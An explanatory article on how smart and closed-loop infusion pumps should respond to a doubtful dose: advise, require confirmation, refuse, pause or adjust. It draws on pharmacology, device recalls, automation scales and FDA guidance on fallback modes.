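# Should an AI-enabled infusion system stop a drug or only advise when a clinician disagrees with it?

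## How infusion pumps work and what a system can do about a doubtful dose

An infusion pump delivers a fluid or drug to a patient at a programmed rate, usually through a thin tube into a vein. Hospitals use pumps for painkillers, sedatives, insulin, antibiotics and drugs that raise low blood pressure. More than 70% of hospital patients receive an intravenous infusion, according to *Theoretical applications of artificial intelligence in smart infusion pump technology* (Mamdani, Walker and colleagues, 2026). A patient in intensive care can have 6 to 12 infusions running at once, according to *Stakeholder perceptions of the safety and assurance of artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Sujan, White and colleagues, 2022). Older pumps ran at whatever rate the user entered. Current pumps, marketed as "smart" pumps, also compare the dose with stored limits, and some newer systems set the dose themselves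 from measurements of the patient.

Such software will sometimes flag a dose that a clinician wants. It may be right, since tired people mistype numbers and pick up the wrong syringe. It may also be wrong, because the patient is unusual or the software lacks the information that explains the dose. The pump's designers have to decide beforehand whether the infusion will then continue with a warning, wait for an answer, stop, or change.

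### From the order to the running infusion

A prescriber, usually a doctor, orders the drug. For a continuous infusion, the order gives a dose or a range of doses, and often a target such as a blood pressure to maintain. A pharmacist or nurse prepares a syringe or bag at a known concentration. A nurse then checks the patient's identity, the prescription and the syringe, programs the pump, loads the syringe and presses start. According to Sujan and colleagues, these manual checks cover about 70 pieces of information for a single insulin infusion.

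Much of the programming is unit conversion. Doctors order many potent drugs by weight of drug per kilogram of patient per minute, while a pump can only move a volume of liquid. The pump therefore calculates:

rate (mL per hour) = dose (micrograms per kg per minute) × weight (kg) × 60 ÷ concentration (micrograms per mL)

One misplaced decimal point in the dose, the patient's weight or the drug concentration can change an infusion rate tenfold. Norepinephrine, which many hospitals list as noradrenaline, is a drug that raises blood pressure (a vasopressor), and clinicians often give it by continuous infusion. A 70 kg patient on 0.1 micrograms per kg per minute needs 7 micrograms a minute, or 420 an hour. If a 50 mL syringe holds 4 mg of the drug (80 micrograms per mL), the pump must deliver 5.25 mL an hour, and the syringe lasts about nine and a half hours. If the dose is entered as 1.0 instead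 of 0.1, the rate rises to 52.5 mL an hour and the syringe is empty in 57 minutes.

Once the infusion is running, the nurse titrates it, raising or lowering the rate until the drug has the intended effect. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *New Automated Insulin Infusion System May Potentially Reduce Medical Errors, Improve Care* (2021) describes the manual routine for insulin. Every hour, the nurse looks up the blood glucose in the patient's record, calculates the new rate by hand using an algorithm, and has a second nurse double-check it. With norepinephrine, the nurse watches the blood pressure on a monitor and may change the dose every few minutes, which leaves less time for this sort of procedure.

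In practice, doctors sometimes give drugs themselves instead of only prescribing them. HSSIB's *Procurement, usability and adoption of ‘smart’ infusion pumps* (2021), a report by England's health safety investigators, describes how three patients at one English hospital trust received overdoses of fentanyl, a strong opioid, from newly introduced smart pumps in 2018. Each time, a doctor had given the extra dose. The manufacturer had assumed that doctors prescribe and nurses administer, and nobody at the trust had challenged that assumption, so the operating procedures did not mention doctors.

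### The drug library and its limits

A drug library is a hospital's list, stored in the pump, of drugs with their concentrations and dose limits. A soft limit triggers a warning that the clinician can override. The pump will not exceed a hard limit while its drug library is in use, so the clinician has to go back and enter an acceptable value. Manufacturers call the software that applies these limits a dose error reduction system. The pump also keeps an event log of what it delivered, which limits the clinician reached and which warnings they overrode.

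Hospitals mostly write their own libraries. HSSIB found that England had no agreed national library and that trusts based their lists on local policies that were often out of date. Setting a limit is also a compromise. Mamdani and colleagues observe that hospitals tend to set broad limits so that one set of numbers covers many kinds of patient without constant alarms, but that this leaves room for overtreatment within the permitted range.

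The check compares one number with another, so an error in either can make the result wrong. This is why the drug library did not stop the fentanyl overdoses. The trust's three critical care units had not agreed on a single concentration, so the user had to enter it, and in all three cases the user entered the wrong one. One doctor intended to give 25 micrograms, but the pump emptied the syringe and delivered about 600. Calculated from the wrong concentration, the dose had appeared to be within range. Staff noticed quickly, and none of the patients came to serious harm.

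Clinicians can also run a pump without its drug library. *Monitoring smart infusion pumps in adult intensive care units* (Narváez-Martínez, Rosas-Santana and colleagues, 2026) examined the 35,738 infusions that pumps in five intensive care units at a Bogotá hospital logged during 2023, the first year of a new monitoring platform. In 34% of them, staff used "basic mode", in which the pump has no record of which drug it is delivering, so no drug-specific limit, hard or soft, could prevent a wrong dose.

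### Closed-loop control

A drug library has no information about how the patient is responding, whereas closed-loop control automatically sets each dose using a sensor reading from the patient. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) lists the parts: a sensor that measures something in the patient, a control algorithm that turns the measurement into a command, and an actuator, here the pump, that carries out the command. Its examples include systems that adjust fluids or blood-pressure drugs according to blood pressure, anaesthetics according to the brain's electrical activity, and insulin according to blood glucose.

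A very simple controller for norepinephrine might apply one line of arithmetic each minute:

new dose = old dose + K × (target pressure − measured pressure)

Suppose, for illustration, that the target is a mean arterial pressure of 65 mmHg, the reading is 58, and K is 0.002 micrograms per kg per minute for each mmHg of shortfall. The shortfall is 7 mmHg, so the controller raises the dose by 0.014, from 0.100 to 0.114. A minute later it takes a new reading and repeats the calculation. K has to be chosen carefully because the drug takes time to act. If K is too large, the controller keeps raising the dose before the earlier increase has taken effect, then overshoots and has to lower it again. Practical designs therefore limit how far and how fast the dose can change, and they include a fallback mode, which the device enters when it detects a fault and stops automatic control.

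The FDA expects such devices to reduce workload and some kinds of error. It also warns of new hazards, including flaws in the algorithm and automation bias, the tendency to believe an automated system's output without checking it.

Hospital equipment staff also use "closed loop" in a second sense, which causes confusion. The trade magazine 24x7 uses "closed-loop interoperability" to mean that the pump imports the medication order from the patient's electronic record and a nurse accepts and verifies the drug, rate, volume and concentration. This loop connects the order to the pump. It has no sensor on the patient, and the software does not choose a dose.

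### What "AI-enabled" covers, and what hospitals have in 2026

Writers on infusion use the term "AI" for very different kinds of software. The simplest kind follows fixed rules, such as a dose limit or a protocol like "if the pressure is under 65, raise the dose by this much".

Other systems model the patient's response with equations for how a drug spreads through the body, how fast the body clears it, and how strongly the patient reacts. In target-controlled infusion, for example, the anaesthetist enters the anaesthetic concentration they want in the brain or blood, and the pump calculates the infusion rate that should produce it. This doesn't require a sensor, though a closed-loop system may combine a model with live readings.

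Finally, machine learning derives the rule from data. Festor, Habli and colleagues (2021), in *Levels of Autonomy and Safety Assurance for AI-based Clinical Decision Systems*, distinguish two forms. Supervised learning fits a program to labelled examples so that it can predict or classify, as in recognising a stroke on a scan. Reinforcement learning produces a policy, a rule for a whole series of decisions, by maximising expected future reward. Their own "AI Clinician" uses reinforcement learning and covers fluids and vasopressors in sepsis, a severe infection with organ failure. They describe three difficulties. Doctors have no agreed gold standard for dosing in sepsis, so the program has no correct answer to train towards. The program cannot learn by trial and error on patients. A single early decision may also affect blood pressure within minutes, the kidneys within days and survival weeks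 later, which makes the reward hard to define.

How much control software has over the pump does not depend on how it reaches its judgement. A one-line rule can stop an infusion, and a complex neural network may only print a suggestion.

The evidence suggests that hospital pumps in 2026 run on fixed rules. Mamdani and colleagues, a panel of pharmacists and informatics specialists from large US and Canadian institutions, wrote in March 2026 that to their knowledge nobody had yet implemented an AI algorithm in smart pump technology. They describe current pumps as largely reactive, with little decision support beyond basic dose-checking. The data connections needed for more advanced support are also uncommon. They cite estimates that only 9% to 15% of US hospitals had connected their pumps to the electronic record by 2021, and many pumps have no link to laboratory results or vital signs.

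This is expert testimony, not a search of regulators' clearance records, so it cannot rule out a recent product or one sold elsewhere. The answer also depends on what counts, and the panel had in mind learning algorithms inside general hospital pumps. Anaesthetists have used target-controlled infusion since the 1990s, and automated insulin delivery is available to people with diabetes outside hospital, but neither is an ordinary ward smart pump. For intensive care, WRAL TechWire's *Startup harnesses AI to improve ICU patient care* describes a system named FUSION that adjusts insulin and dextrose every 5 to 10 minutes based on a glucose sensor, "using AI". A press article about a startup is weak evidence that hospitals use the system or that its AI is machine learning. In 2021, Festor and colleagues wrote about prototypes for closed-loop sedation and blood pressure control in the operating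 room.

The panel thinks only modest uses of AI are attainable soon: finding patterns in pump logs, keeping drug libraries current, and warning of drugs that should not be given through the same line. It considers dynamic dose adjustment a later goal. In its 2023 guidance, FDA makes no specific recommendations on machine learning in closed-loop devices and asks developers to discuss such designs with the agency.

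### Five responses to a doubtful dose

A system can respond to a doubtful dose in five ways, whatever method is used to judge the dose. Engineers sometimes call the pause in this table an "abort".

| Response | What the system does | Who starts the action | Who has the last word | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advise | Warns or recommends; the infusion runs as the clinician set it | Clinician | Clinician | The clinician's setting runs |
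| Require confirmation | Holds a new setting until the clinician confirms it | Clinician | Clinician | The old setting runs on |
| Refuse | Will not start or apply a setting, whatever the clinician confirms | Clinician | System, while its limit is in force | The old setting runs on |
| Pause | Stops a running infusion by itself | System | Normally the clinician, by restarting | No drug flows |
| Adjust | Changes the dose by itself without waiting for approval | System | Normally the clinician, by taking manual control | The system's dose runs |

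A real pump's soft limit can fall in either of the first two rows. The pump is advising if it shows a message and runs at the new rate, and requiring confirmation if it waits for someone to press a key first. In the second case, the patient stays on the old dose if the nurse has already turned away from the pump.

The last three columns are separate because the everyday words "advisory" and "autonomous" blur the differences between them. Few people would call a hard limit autonomous, since it never starts anything, yet a clinician cannot override it. A closed-loop controller starts every dose change, but a nurse may still be able to stop it immediately by switching it off. Distance from the patient adds to the confusion. MD PnP (2023), a programme on connected medical devices at Massachusetts General Hospital, lists uses of remote control such as adjusting a vasopressor or pausing oxytocin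 from outside the room. A person starts those actions and has the final say, so remote control does not make the pump more autonomous.

Software that changes a dose without a clinician's approval is adjusting the dose rather than advising on it, even if the clinician has a chance to object. Product descriptions are most likely to be unclear about what happens when nobody responds. For example, software might recommend a lower dose and apply it after sixty seconds unless the nurse objects. Its maker could call this a recommendation and truthfully say that the nurse has the last word, but a nurse who is busy at the next bed will come back to a dose that nobody chose. The length of the countdown affects how likely someone is to step in, but the software is still adjusting the dose.

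### One change of dose under each response

The 70 kg patient is on norepinephrine at 0.1 micrograms per kg per minute, or 7 micrograms a minute. A nurse enters 1.0, which is 70 micrograms a minute. The nurse may have meant to re-enter 0.10 after a syringe change and misplaced the decimal point, in which case the patient is about to get ten times the dose that was keeping their blood pressure steady. Or the patient's blood pressure may have just collapsed, and a doctor at the bedside may have called for 1.0 immediately.

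An ordinary smart pump has the drug, the weight, the concentration and the two doses to go on, and these are identical in the two situations. Only the blood pressure differs, and Narváez-Martínez and colleagues state that smart pumps cannot detect changes in a patient's condition. The Bogotá hospital in their study had set its upper hard limit for noradrenaline at 0.8 micrograms per kg per minute, and the pumps blocked 270 attempts to exceed that limit or go below the lower one. The attempts above the maximum ranged from 0.9 to 280. For a 70 kg patient, 280 would mean nearly 20 mg a minute, about five full syringes of the strength described earlier, and must have been a typing error or a confusion of units. An entry of 0.9 may well have been a considered decision for a patient in deep shock. The researchers treat the blocks as harm prevented, but the log doesn't show which entries were mistakes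 and which were deliberate.

If the pump only advises, it raises the dose to 70 micrograms a minute and shows a warning, so the collapsing patient gets the higher dose without delay. If the entry was a slip, the overdose runs until someone reads the warning and acts on it, and clinicians override many such warnings.

If the pump requires confirmation, it stays at 7 micrograms a minute until the nurse presses the key. This gives the nurse a chance to catch a mistyped rate before any drug flows at that rate. If the nurse intended the new rate, confirmation delays it by a few seconds, or much longer if the emergency has pulled them away from the pump and they assume the new dose is already running.

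Whether the pump refuses a dose depends on where the hospital set the hard limit. In Bogotá the pump would have blocked 1.0, but the nurse could still have entered 0.8, which is 56 micrograms a minute and eight times the old dose. The hard limit therefore works as a cap, which catches a slip but also holds a patient in collapse to four fifths of the intended dose, after some delay. The nurse could also leave the library and program the blocked rate in basic mode, but would then lose every other limit too. With a hard limit of 2.0, the pump would have accepted 1.0 even if it was a slip.

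A pause is unsuitable in either situation, because the patient needed 7 micrograms a minute before the change and still needs at least roughly that. If the infusion stops, the effect of norepinephrine fades within minutes. A designer who wants to catch the tenfold jump could keep the previous rate running and either refuse the new setting or hold it for confirmation.

If the system adjusts, it might cut the dose to 0.15, or treat the nurse's entry as only a request and keep adjusting the dose to the blood pressure. This could serve the patient well in both situations if the pressure reading is correct, but it could do great harm if the reading is false. For example, a pressure sensor that has slipped below the level of the heart reads too high, so the controller would withdraw the drug from a patient in collapse.

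The blood pressure reading would improve all of these responses, so its benefit shouldn't be credited to the adjusting system alone. A pump that only advises could use the same reading to stay silent when the pressure is 40 and sound an alarm when it is 90. This is a reason to connect the pump to the monitor, but it doesn't settle whether the software should act by itself.

### Scales of automation

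Researchers usually describe such systems by their level of automation. One scale comes from Safety Assurance of Autonomous Intravenous Medication Management Systems (SAM), a project on intensive care pumps. The Assuring Autonomy International Programme, a venture of the University of York and Lloyd's Register Foundation, funded the project. *Human Factors of Using Artificial Intelligence for Patient Care* lists NHS Digital and Human Reliability Associates, a safety consultancy, among the partners. According to the Health Research Authority's *Safety assurance of autonomous IV medication management systems (SAM)*, the project ran for just under eighteen months and was undertaken because infusions require many checks and people are often unreliable at checking.

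The team studied the work around the pump more than the pump itself. The University of York's *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Intravenous Medication Management Systems (SAM)* lists three methods of analysis. One traces how ordinary variation in linked tasks can combine to cause problems, another predicts human errors, and the third is NHS Digital's approach to safety. The team also interviewed 26 people for 20 to 45 minutes each between May and November 2019, and Sujan and colleagues published the interviews. The interviewees were 4 former intensive care patients, 13 hospital staff, 5 technology developers and 4 regulators. The patients and staff came from one English hospital with a 16-bed intensive care unit. Everyone considered the same case, a 68-year-old with type 2 diabetes and sepsis who needs intravenous insulin. The team chose insulin because lay people understand blood sugar and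 the clinical protocol is fairly simple.

The interviews are therefore evidence of what people expect from a pump the researchers described to them, not of how such a pump performs. Insulin is also a more forgiving example than norepinephrine, because nurses adjust insulin hourly.

York's summary gives four scenarios of use, while the published article gives three stages. They appear below beside Festor and colleagues' scale, which can apply to self-driving cars as well as drug dosing. Level 0 has no AI. At level 1, clinicians can see a recommendation and may ignore it. At level 2, the AI changes doses while a human continually checks. At level 3, the AI changes doses and alerts a human when it is uncertain. Level 4 has no human backup, and Festor and colleagues consider it unrealistic at present and perhaps never desirable in healthcare.

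| SAM stage | Checks and programming | Changes of rate | Nearest level in Festor and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Nurse checks by hand, enters the program and limits, presses start | Nurse, following the protocol | 0 |
| Automated | Barcodes; the pump programs itself and selects its limits with no final human confirmation | Pre-programmed protocol; the system calls the nurse if known facts make it likely to fail | No clear match |
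| Autonomous | As above, and the system also selects the protocol | System, from continuous glucose readings, within preset limits | 2 or 3, depending on supervision |

The middle row fits badly because the two scales measure different things. SAM's stages follow the tasks that pass from nurse to machine, while Festor and colleagues rank systems by who makes the final decision and how closely a human watches. The automated pump takes over much of the nurse's work and alerts the nurse only for exceptions, which resembles level 3, but it makes decisions by matching barcodes to stored rules, so one could put it at level 0. Festor and colleagues class closed-loop drug dosing in surgery as level 2 because an anaesthetist supervises throughout and can take over at any point. The same controller, running the same software, would be level 3 in an intensive care unit where one nurse has many infusions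 to mind.

Neither scale accounts for a device that refuses a dose. MD PnP's *Draft SaAMS Collaborative Community Charter and ACLIVA project* (2024) puts the dose limits of infusion pumps among the lower levels of autonomy and automated anaesthesia among the higher. This is a reasonable ranking of sophistication, but it is almost the reverse of how the systems would rank by their power to overrule a clinician. An anaesthetist can switch the automated system off, but a nurse who reaches a hard limit cannot give the dose through the pump without leaving the drug library.

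SAM's top stage also covers two different responses, since Sujan and colleagues describe the autonomous system as able to change the infusion within hard limits or stop it. For the patient with diabetes, the difference may be small over half an hour. The patient on norepinephrine would still get some vasopressor if the system reduced the dose, but none if it stopped the infusion.

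## When stopping an infusion is safe and when it harms the patient

A safe state is the condition a system should enter when staff can no longer rely on it to treat the patient correctly. For much machinery, such as a power saw, that state is "off". Infusion pumps also stop when they detect air or a blockage in the line. But stopping a pump is harmless only if the patient can do without the drug. If norepinephrine is maintaining a patient's blood pressure, stopping the pump withdraws that treatment, even if no one decided to.

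Stopping an infusion is a dosing decision like any other, with the new dose set at zero. Its safety depends mostly on how fast the drug wears off and what happens to the patient without it.

### How quickly a drug fades

A drug's half-life is the time the body takes to clear half of it from the blood. If C0 is the concentration when the infusion stops, t is the time since then and h is the half-life, the concentration left is:

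C(t) = C0 × 2^(−t/h)

Pfizer's US label for *norepinephrine bitartrate injection, USP* gives a mean half-life of about 2.4 minutes, so about 24% of the drug remains five minutes after the infusion stops. Morphine has a half-life of roughly 2 hours, so about 97% remains after the same five minutes.

| Drug | Half-life used | Left after 5 minutes | Left after 30 minutes | Left after 2 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
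| Norepinephrine (vasopressor) | 2.4 minutes | 24% | under 0.1% | none |
| Insulin, into a vein | 5 minutes | 50% | 2% | none |
| Heparin (prevents clots) | 90 minutes | 96% | 79% | 40% |
| Morphine (opioid) | 2 hours | 97% | 84% | 50% |
| Midazolam (sedative) | 3 hours | 98% | 89% | 63% |

Only the norepinephrine half-life in this table comes from a drug label. The others are rounded textbook values, and actual half-lives vary widely between patients, especially when the liver or kidneys are failing.

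The formula describes how much of the drug is in the blood, but the drug's effect can fade faster or more slowly than that amount. According to Pfizer's label, norepinephrine stops raising blood pressure within one to two minutes of the end of the infusion, mainly because nerve endings take up the drug and break it down. By then, the formula still leaves 56% to 75% of the drug in the blood, so it probably understates the urgency. Morphine's effect can fade more slowly than the formula suggests. The drug passes slowly from the blood into the brain, so a patient's breathing may keep slowing for some minutes after the pump has stopped.

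A single half-life also poorly predicts how long the effects of fentanyl and many sedatives last after an infusion stops. Fat and muscle absorb these drugs during a long infusion and release them afterwards, so the effect lasts much longer after three days of infusion than after one hour.

### What a stop does to each kind of patient

Stopping a vasopressor lowers blood pressure almost at once, so the brain, heart and kidneys receive less blood. In a patient who depends heavily on the drug, this can lead to cardiac arrest. Because the drug has a short half-life, reducing the rate corrects an overdose quickly. If a mistyped rate has given a patient ten times the intended dose, the body clears about three quarters of the excess within five minutes of returning to the old rate, and the patient never goes without the drug. There is therefore rarely a good reason for software to cut the rate to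 zero when it detects a possible vasopressor overdose.

**Opioids.** Too much opioid slows breathing and can stop it. Pausing the pump prevents the drug from building up further, but it does not reverse an overdose. Suppose a patient has been on a constant morphine infusion for two hours, and the level in the blood has reached half of its eventual plateau. Fifteen minutes later, the level will be 54% of the plateau if the pump keeps running and 46% if it pauses. After an hour the levels will be 65% and 35%, but a patient who has stopped breathing cannot wait that long. Someone has to support the patient's breathing and usually give naloxone, which blocks the opioid's effect.

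A pause also comes too late if the patient has already received the drug. In one of the fentanyl overdoses at the English hospital trust, the pump had emptied its syringe into the patient.

Mistakenly pausing an opioid usually does little harm. Pain returns gradually because most of the drug is still in the blood, and the patient can often call for help. This is why designers have built automatic pauses mainly around opioids. Pausing is riskier with remifentanil, an opioid that anaesthetists use during surgery, because it wears off within minutes. It is also riskier for a patient who has taken opioids for weeks, who can go into withdrawal.

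Intravenous insulin leaves the blood within minutes, but its effect on blood glucose lasts somewhat longer. Pausing the infusion is right when glucose is falling too low, though the patient may also need glucose because the insulin already given is still working. After a mistaken pause, glucose rises over hours, and a nurse who checks it hourly will normally notice. A mistaken pause is riskier for people with type 1 diabetes, who make almost no insulin. Without it, they can develop ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, within hours.

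Recalled wearable insulin pumps provide some evidence that stopping an infusion can harm patients. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *3 medical device recalls to know*, a software fault in certain Tandem Mobi pumps could trigger false motor-failure alerts and stop insulin delivery, and the fault was associated with four reported serious injuries. An intensive care unit should catch the same fault sooner, because people wear these pumps at home, where nobody measures their glucose hourly.

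With insulin, the safe state of one pump can also depend on another. Many patients on insulin receive glucose or liquid feed through a separate pump. If that pump stops while the insulin continues at the same rate, blood glucose can fall dangerously low.

**Sedatives.** Patients wake within minutes when a short propofol infusion stops. Someone on a ventilator may then panic and pull out the breathing tube. If they have also had a muscle relaxant, they may be awake but unable to move or signal. Midazolam wears off over hours, so staff have much longer to notice that the infusion has stopped. For a sedated patient breathing without a ventilator, too much drug is usually the greater danger, so pausing makes more sense. The safe state for the same sedative can therefore differ between an intensive care bed and an endoscopy room.

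Interrupting **heparin** for a few minutes hardly matters, since 96% of the drug remains after five minutes. But if nobody notices the interruption for half a night, a patient with a mechanical heart valve or a clot in the lung can be left without protection against clotting. When a patient is bleeding, stopping the infusion is right, but the drug wears off slowly, so doctors who can't wait give protamine to neutralise it.

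### Pumps that already stop by themselves

Hospitals have long used pumps that stop for ordinary safety alarms without a clinician's decision. According to *Reduce IV Pump Alarms*, a marketing page from the manufacturer ICU Medical, a smart pump immediately stops delivery and sounds an alarm when it detects a blockage between itself and the patient. A pump also stops when its sensor detects air in the line, because a large bubble in the bloodstream can be fatal. But the sensor may respond to a harmless amount of air, or to dirt when there is no air.

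Air-in-line alarms are among the most frequent pump alarms, and solutions prone to foaming can set them off repeatedly, according to *A multiphase, multimethod protocol for evaluating air-in-line alarms and infusion-technology usability* (2026), a plan for a study of cancer drugs. Stopping a cancer drug because of a bubble delays treatment and adds to the nurse's work, but stopping epinephrine or norepinephrine for the same reason takes away the patient's blood pressure support.

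In *Journal Examines Safety Issues Around Use of IV Pumps* (2025), a release from the American Association of Critical-Care Nurses, nursing professor Karen Giuliano says that most smart pump alarms are technical and have no clinical meaning for the patient, even when the drug is high-risk. She adds that the alarms do not distinguish critical from noncritical events. An AI-triggered pause would add another cause of interruption to a device that already interrupts too readily.

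Restarting an infusion has its own delays and dangers. A syringe pump's mechanism has slack, so the motor may turn for a while before the plunger moves. The pumps examined in *Types and Frequency of Infusion Pump Alarms and Infusion-Interruption to Infusion-Recovery Times* (2019) have a "Fast Start" feature to take up this slack. Drug also stays in the tubing after a stop. In a case published by AHRQ, the US agency for healthcare quality, staff stopped a heart surgery patient's norepinephrine at 21:00 and connected a 250 mL bag of fluid to the same line at 08:00 the next day. The patient began to sweat, and her heart rate and blood pressure rose sharply, apparently because the fluid had pushed the leftover drug into her all at once.

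### Syringe changes

The best evidence that short interruptions matter comes from routine changes of norepinephrine syringes, which are small and need frequent replacement. Syringes empty sooner at higher doses, so the patients who depend most on the drug need the most changes.

*Automatic versus manual changeovers of norepinephrine infusion pumps in critically ill adults* (2015) explains the "quick change" method. The nurse loads a full syringe into a second pump, sets it to the same rate as the first and connects it to a three-way tap. Turning the tap opens the new infusion and closes the old one. Even with this method, the flow can change briefly at the switch, so some risk remains.

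*Changeovers of vasoactive drug infusion pumps* (Argaud, Cour and colleagues, 2007) compared incidents in an intensive care unit before and after the unit standardised the quick change. Incidents were changes of more than 20 mmHg in systolic blood pressure (the peak pressure at each heartbeat), changes of more than 20 beats per minute in heart rate, and abnormal heart rhythms. *Predictors of haemodynamic instability during the changeover of norepinephrine infusion pumps* (Cour, Bénet and colleagues, 2016) looked for risk factors for unstable circulation over a year in which smart pumps performed the changeovers automatically under a standard protocol. It describes unstable circulation after a norepinephrine changeover as frequent.

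These studies measured swings in blood pressure and heart rate, not lasting injury, and either a surge or a gap in drug delivery can cause a swing. They are still a strong reason not to treat a pause as neutral. During a changeover, a nurse is at the bedside with a second pump ready, but when software pauses an infusion by itself, there may be nobody there and no replacement prepared.

### Recalls for unexpected stops

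US regulators have treated unexpected stops as a serious hazard. FDA put all three of the 2026 notices about Fresenius Kabi's Ivenix large-volume pump in its most serious category of recall. It classified the first on February 25, according to *FDA flags critical software issue in infusion pumps* in Becker's Hospital Review.

FDA's *Infusion Pump Software Correction* describes two faults behind that first recall. After long use on battery power, the pump could miscalculate its remaining charge and shut down without the usual countdown of warnings. The other fault occurred when a user typed a rate with two leading zeros, such as 0010, that exceeded the drug library's limits. The pump should only have refused the rate, but pressing "Back" or "OK" froze it in an alarm state and could stop an infusion that was already running.

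Fresenius Kabi corrected both faults in software version 5.10.2 but introduced a new one. According to FDA's *Infusion Pump Correction* of July 2026, the new version could report a false battery-health value, typically 69%, and set off an alarm that shut the pump down within five minutes unless someone plugged it in. The notice lists critically ill patients and patients on drugs with short half-lives as being at greatest risk, and advises sending a nurse with them whenever staff move them. As of April 30, the company had reported no serious injuries from this fault.

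FDA's *Infusion Pump Correction*, a separate notice that month, covers Ivenix pumps that have been dropped or jarred, which can loosen a cable without visible damage. The touchscreen may then register random touches or fail to respond to the user, which can interrupt treatment. As of May 6, Fresenius Kabi had reported two serious injuries and no deaths.

Other manufacturers have had similar problems. In July 2025, ICU Medical warned that certain sequences of programming and alarms could leave its Plum Duo pump unresponsive, according to FDA's *Infusion Pump Correction*. Hospitals that could not spare the pumps were told to pay close attention to the "CONFIRM STOP" message, which asks for a yes or no after a user presses "STOP". ICU Medical evidently considered an accidental stop dangerous enough to require confirmation from the user, and a pump that pauses by itself has no such check. HealthExec's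 *FDA issues Class I safety alert on malfunctioning infusion pumps* described how Smiths Medical's CADD-Solis pump could falsely report a blockage and interrupt the infusion. Neither fault had led to a reported injury.

The small number of reported injuries is somewhat reassuring, but it doesn't give a rate of harm. The notices don't include how often the pumps stopped or what they were delivering at the time. Staff may also blame a sudden fall in blood pressure on the patient's illness and never report the pump.

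### When the drug stops but the pump does not

A pump can also show a normal rate while little or no drug reaches the patient. A conventional pump detects a blocked line only when the pressure in the tubing passes a threshold, and at a low flow the pressure builds slowly. *Multi-infusion with integrated multiple pressure sensing allows earlier detection of line occlusions* (2021) reports detection delays of up to two hours at 1 mL an hour or less. A vasopressor wears off well before then. When the blockage clears, the built-up pressure can push a sudden extra dose into the vein.

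Critically ill patients are particularly exposed because doctors often limit their fluids, so pharmacists make up stronger solutions. If the norepinephrine syringe described earlier were four times as strong, the rate would fall from 5.25 to about 1.3 mL an hour. Such rates are common. In the pump logs used in *Determinants of Intravenous Infusion Longevity and Infusion Failure* (2023), 60% of infusions ran at less than 2 mL an hour.

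A 2026 recall concerns the same low rates. *FDA Updates BD Alaris Infusion Set Recall, Warns of Worse Pump Performance* (2026) reports that some tubing sets for BD's Alaris pump deliver much less accurately than the company had claimed, most often at rates below 1 mL an hour. *FDA Early Alert* (2026) extends the correction to kits containing the same sets and reports that patients can receive too much drug, too little or none. BD had reported no serious injuries as of August 19, but FDA warned that users may not recognise the tubing as the cause when a patient's condition changes.

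*Soundless Trouble* (2024) describes how hard this can be to recognise. A 53-year-old woman with septic shock was on noradrenaline and adrenaline, and her blood pressure swung between 90/50 and 200/140 within seconds. Her pump was calibrated and fully charged, with its alarm limits at the minimum. Staff first tested the line that measured her blood pressure, and found the cause only when they inspected the infusion pumps.

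Any software that judges doses must account for the difference between the dose commanded and the dose delivered. A closed-loop controller usually records only the rate it commanded, not the amount that reached the vein. If a vasopressor line is blocked, the controller will respond to the patient's falling blood pressure by raising the rate, and the patient may receive the excess when the blockage clears. FDA lists a mismatch between the commanded and delivered amounts among the hazards that makers of closed-loop devices should analyse.

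### Alternatives to a full stop

Software that has lost confidence in a dose, or in its own readings, has several options short of zero.

The system can **hold the last rate**. This suits a vasopressor when a blood pressure sensor comes loose, since the last rate was probably close to what the patient needed. But the fault may have already changed that rate. Suppose the sensor slipped and read too high for ten minutes before the software detected the fault, and the controller cut norepinephrine from 0.10 to 0.03 micrograms per kg per minute in that time. Holding 0.03 would continue the underdose, so a better design would return to the rate from before the readings became doubtful.

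The system can **switch to a preset rate** that a clinician chose for this patient and that a sensor fault cannot corrupt. But the patient's needs change, so staff have to keep the rate up to date. A backup rate of 0.1 entered at noon may be far too low by evening if the shock has worsened.

The system can **taper** the drug, lowering the rate in steps. A taper is useful when there is good reason to think the dose is too high but a sudden stop would be dangerous. It gives the body time to adjust and a clinician time to arrive, but if nobody arrives, the patient still ends up without the drug.

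The system can also **refuse only increases**. The current infusion continues, and staff can lower the rate but not raise it. This works well for heparin, insulin and opioids, where an excessive dose is usually the more urgent danger. It works badly for a vasopressor in a patient who is collapsing, because that patient needs a higher dose.

| Situation | Reasonable first response | Main risk that remains |
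|---|---|---|
| Norepinephrine, blood pressure signal lost | Hold a recent reliable rate and call staff | The patient's need changes |
| Norepinephrine, tenfold jump entered | Keep the old rate and ask for confirmation | A delay if the jump was intended |
| Opioid, breathing slowing | Pause and call staff | The drug already given keeps acting |
| Insulin, glucose falling low | Pause and call staff | Glucose keeps falling for a time |
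| Insulin, glucose signal lost | Refuse increases; use a cautious preset rate for a limited time | Glucose drifts unseen |
| Heparin, doubtful rise in dose | Refuse the increase | Too little protection if the rise was right |

The pairings in this table follow from the pharmacology above. They are not a published protocol, and an individual patient may need something different.

### Fallback modes and taking back control

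FDA's 2023 guidance on closed-loop devices doesn't assume that a failing device should stop the drug. The infusion may well continue in a fallback mode, which the guidance defines using clause 3.11 of IEC 60601-1-10, an international standard for devices that automatically control something in a patient's body. The guidance refers manufacturers to clause 8.2.2.3 of the same standard for the design of such modes.

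In one example from the guidance, a device delivering a drug in closed-loop mode can respond to a disconnected sensor by notifying the user and switching to an open-loop mode, in which "therapy continues to be delivered at a pre-determined level". FDA does not present this as a rule for every drug. It notes elsewhere in the guidance that safe mitigations differ between patient populations, settings and clinical workflows, and none of the guidance's recommendations are binding.

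Its recommendations about users are more specific. A fallback mode should not obstruct a user who is trying to take over treatment. If the mode depends on someone responding, the manufacturer should consider how long that person will take to react, whether they can reach the necessary controls and what training they need, and should then verify that users can do the task. These conditions are hard to meet with a vasopressor, because a fallback that stops norepinephrine and sounds an alarm leaves only a minute or two before the drug's effect is gone. A fallback that keeps infusing at a reasonable rate can allow much longer.

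The device should also give the user the information needed to take over. FDA lists the amount of drug delivered in automatic mode, the history of vital signs, the reason for the switch and how to resolve the problem. Without this information, a nurse may see a normal blood pressure and not realize that the controller had doubled the dose over the past hour to maintain it.

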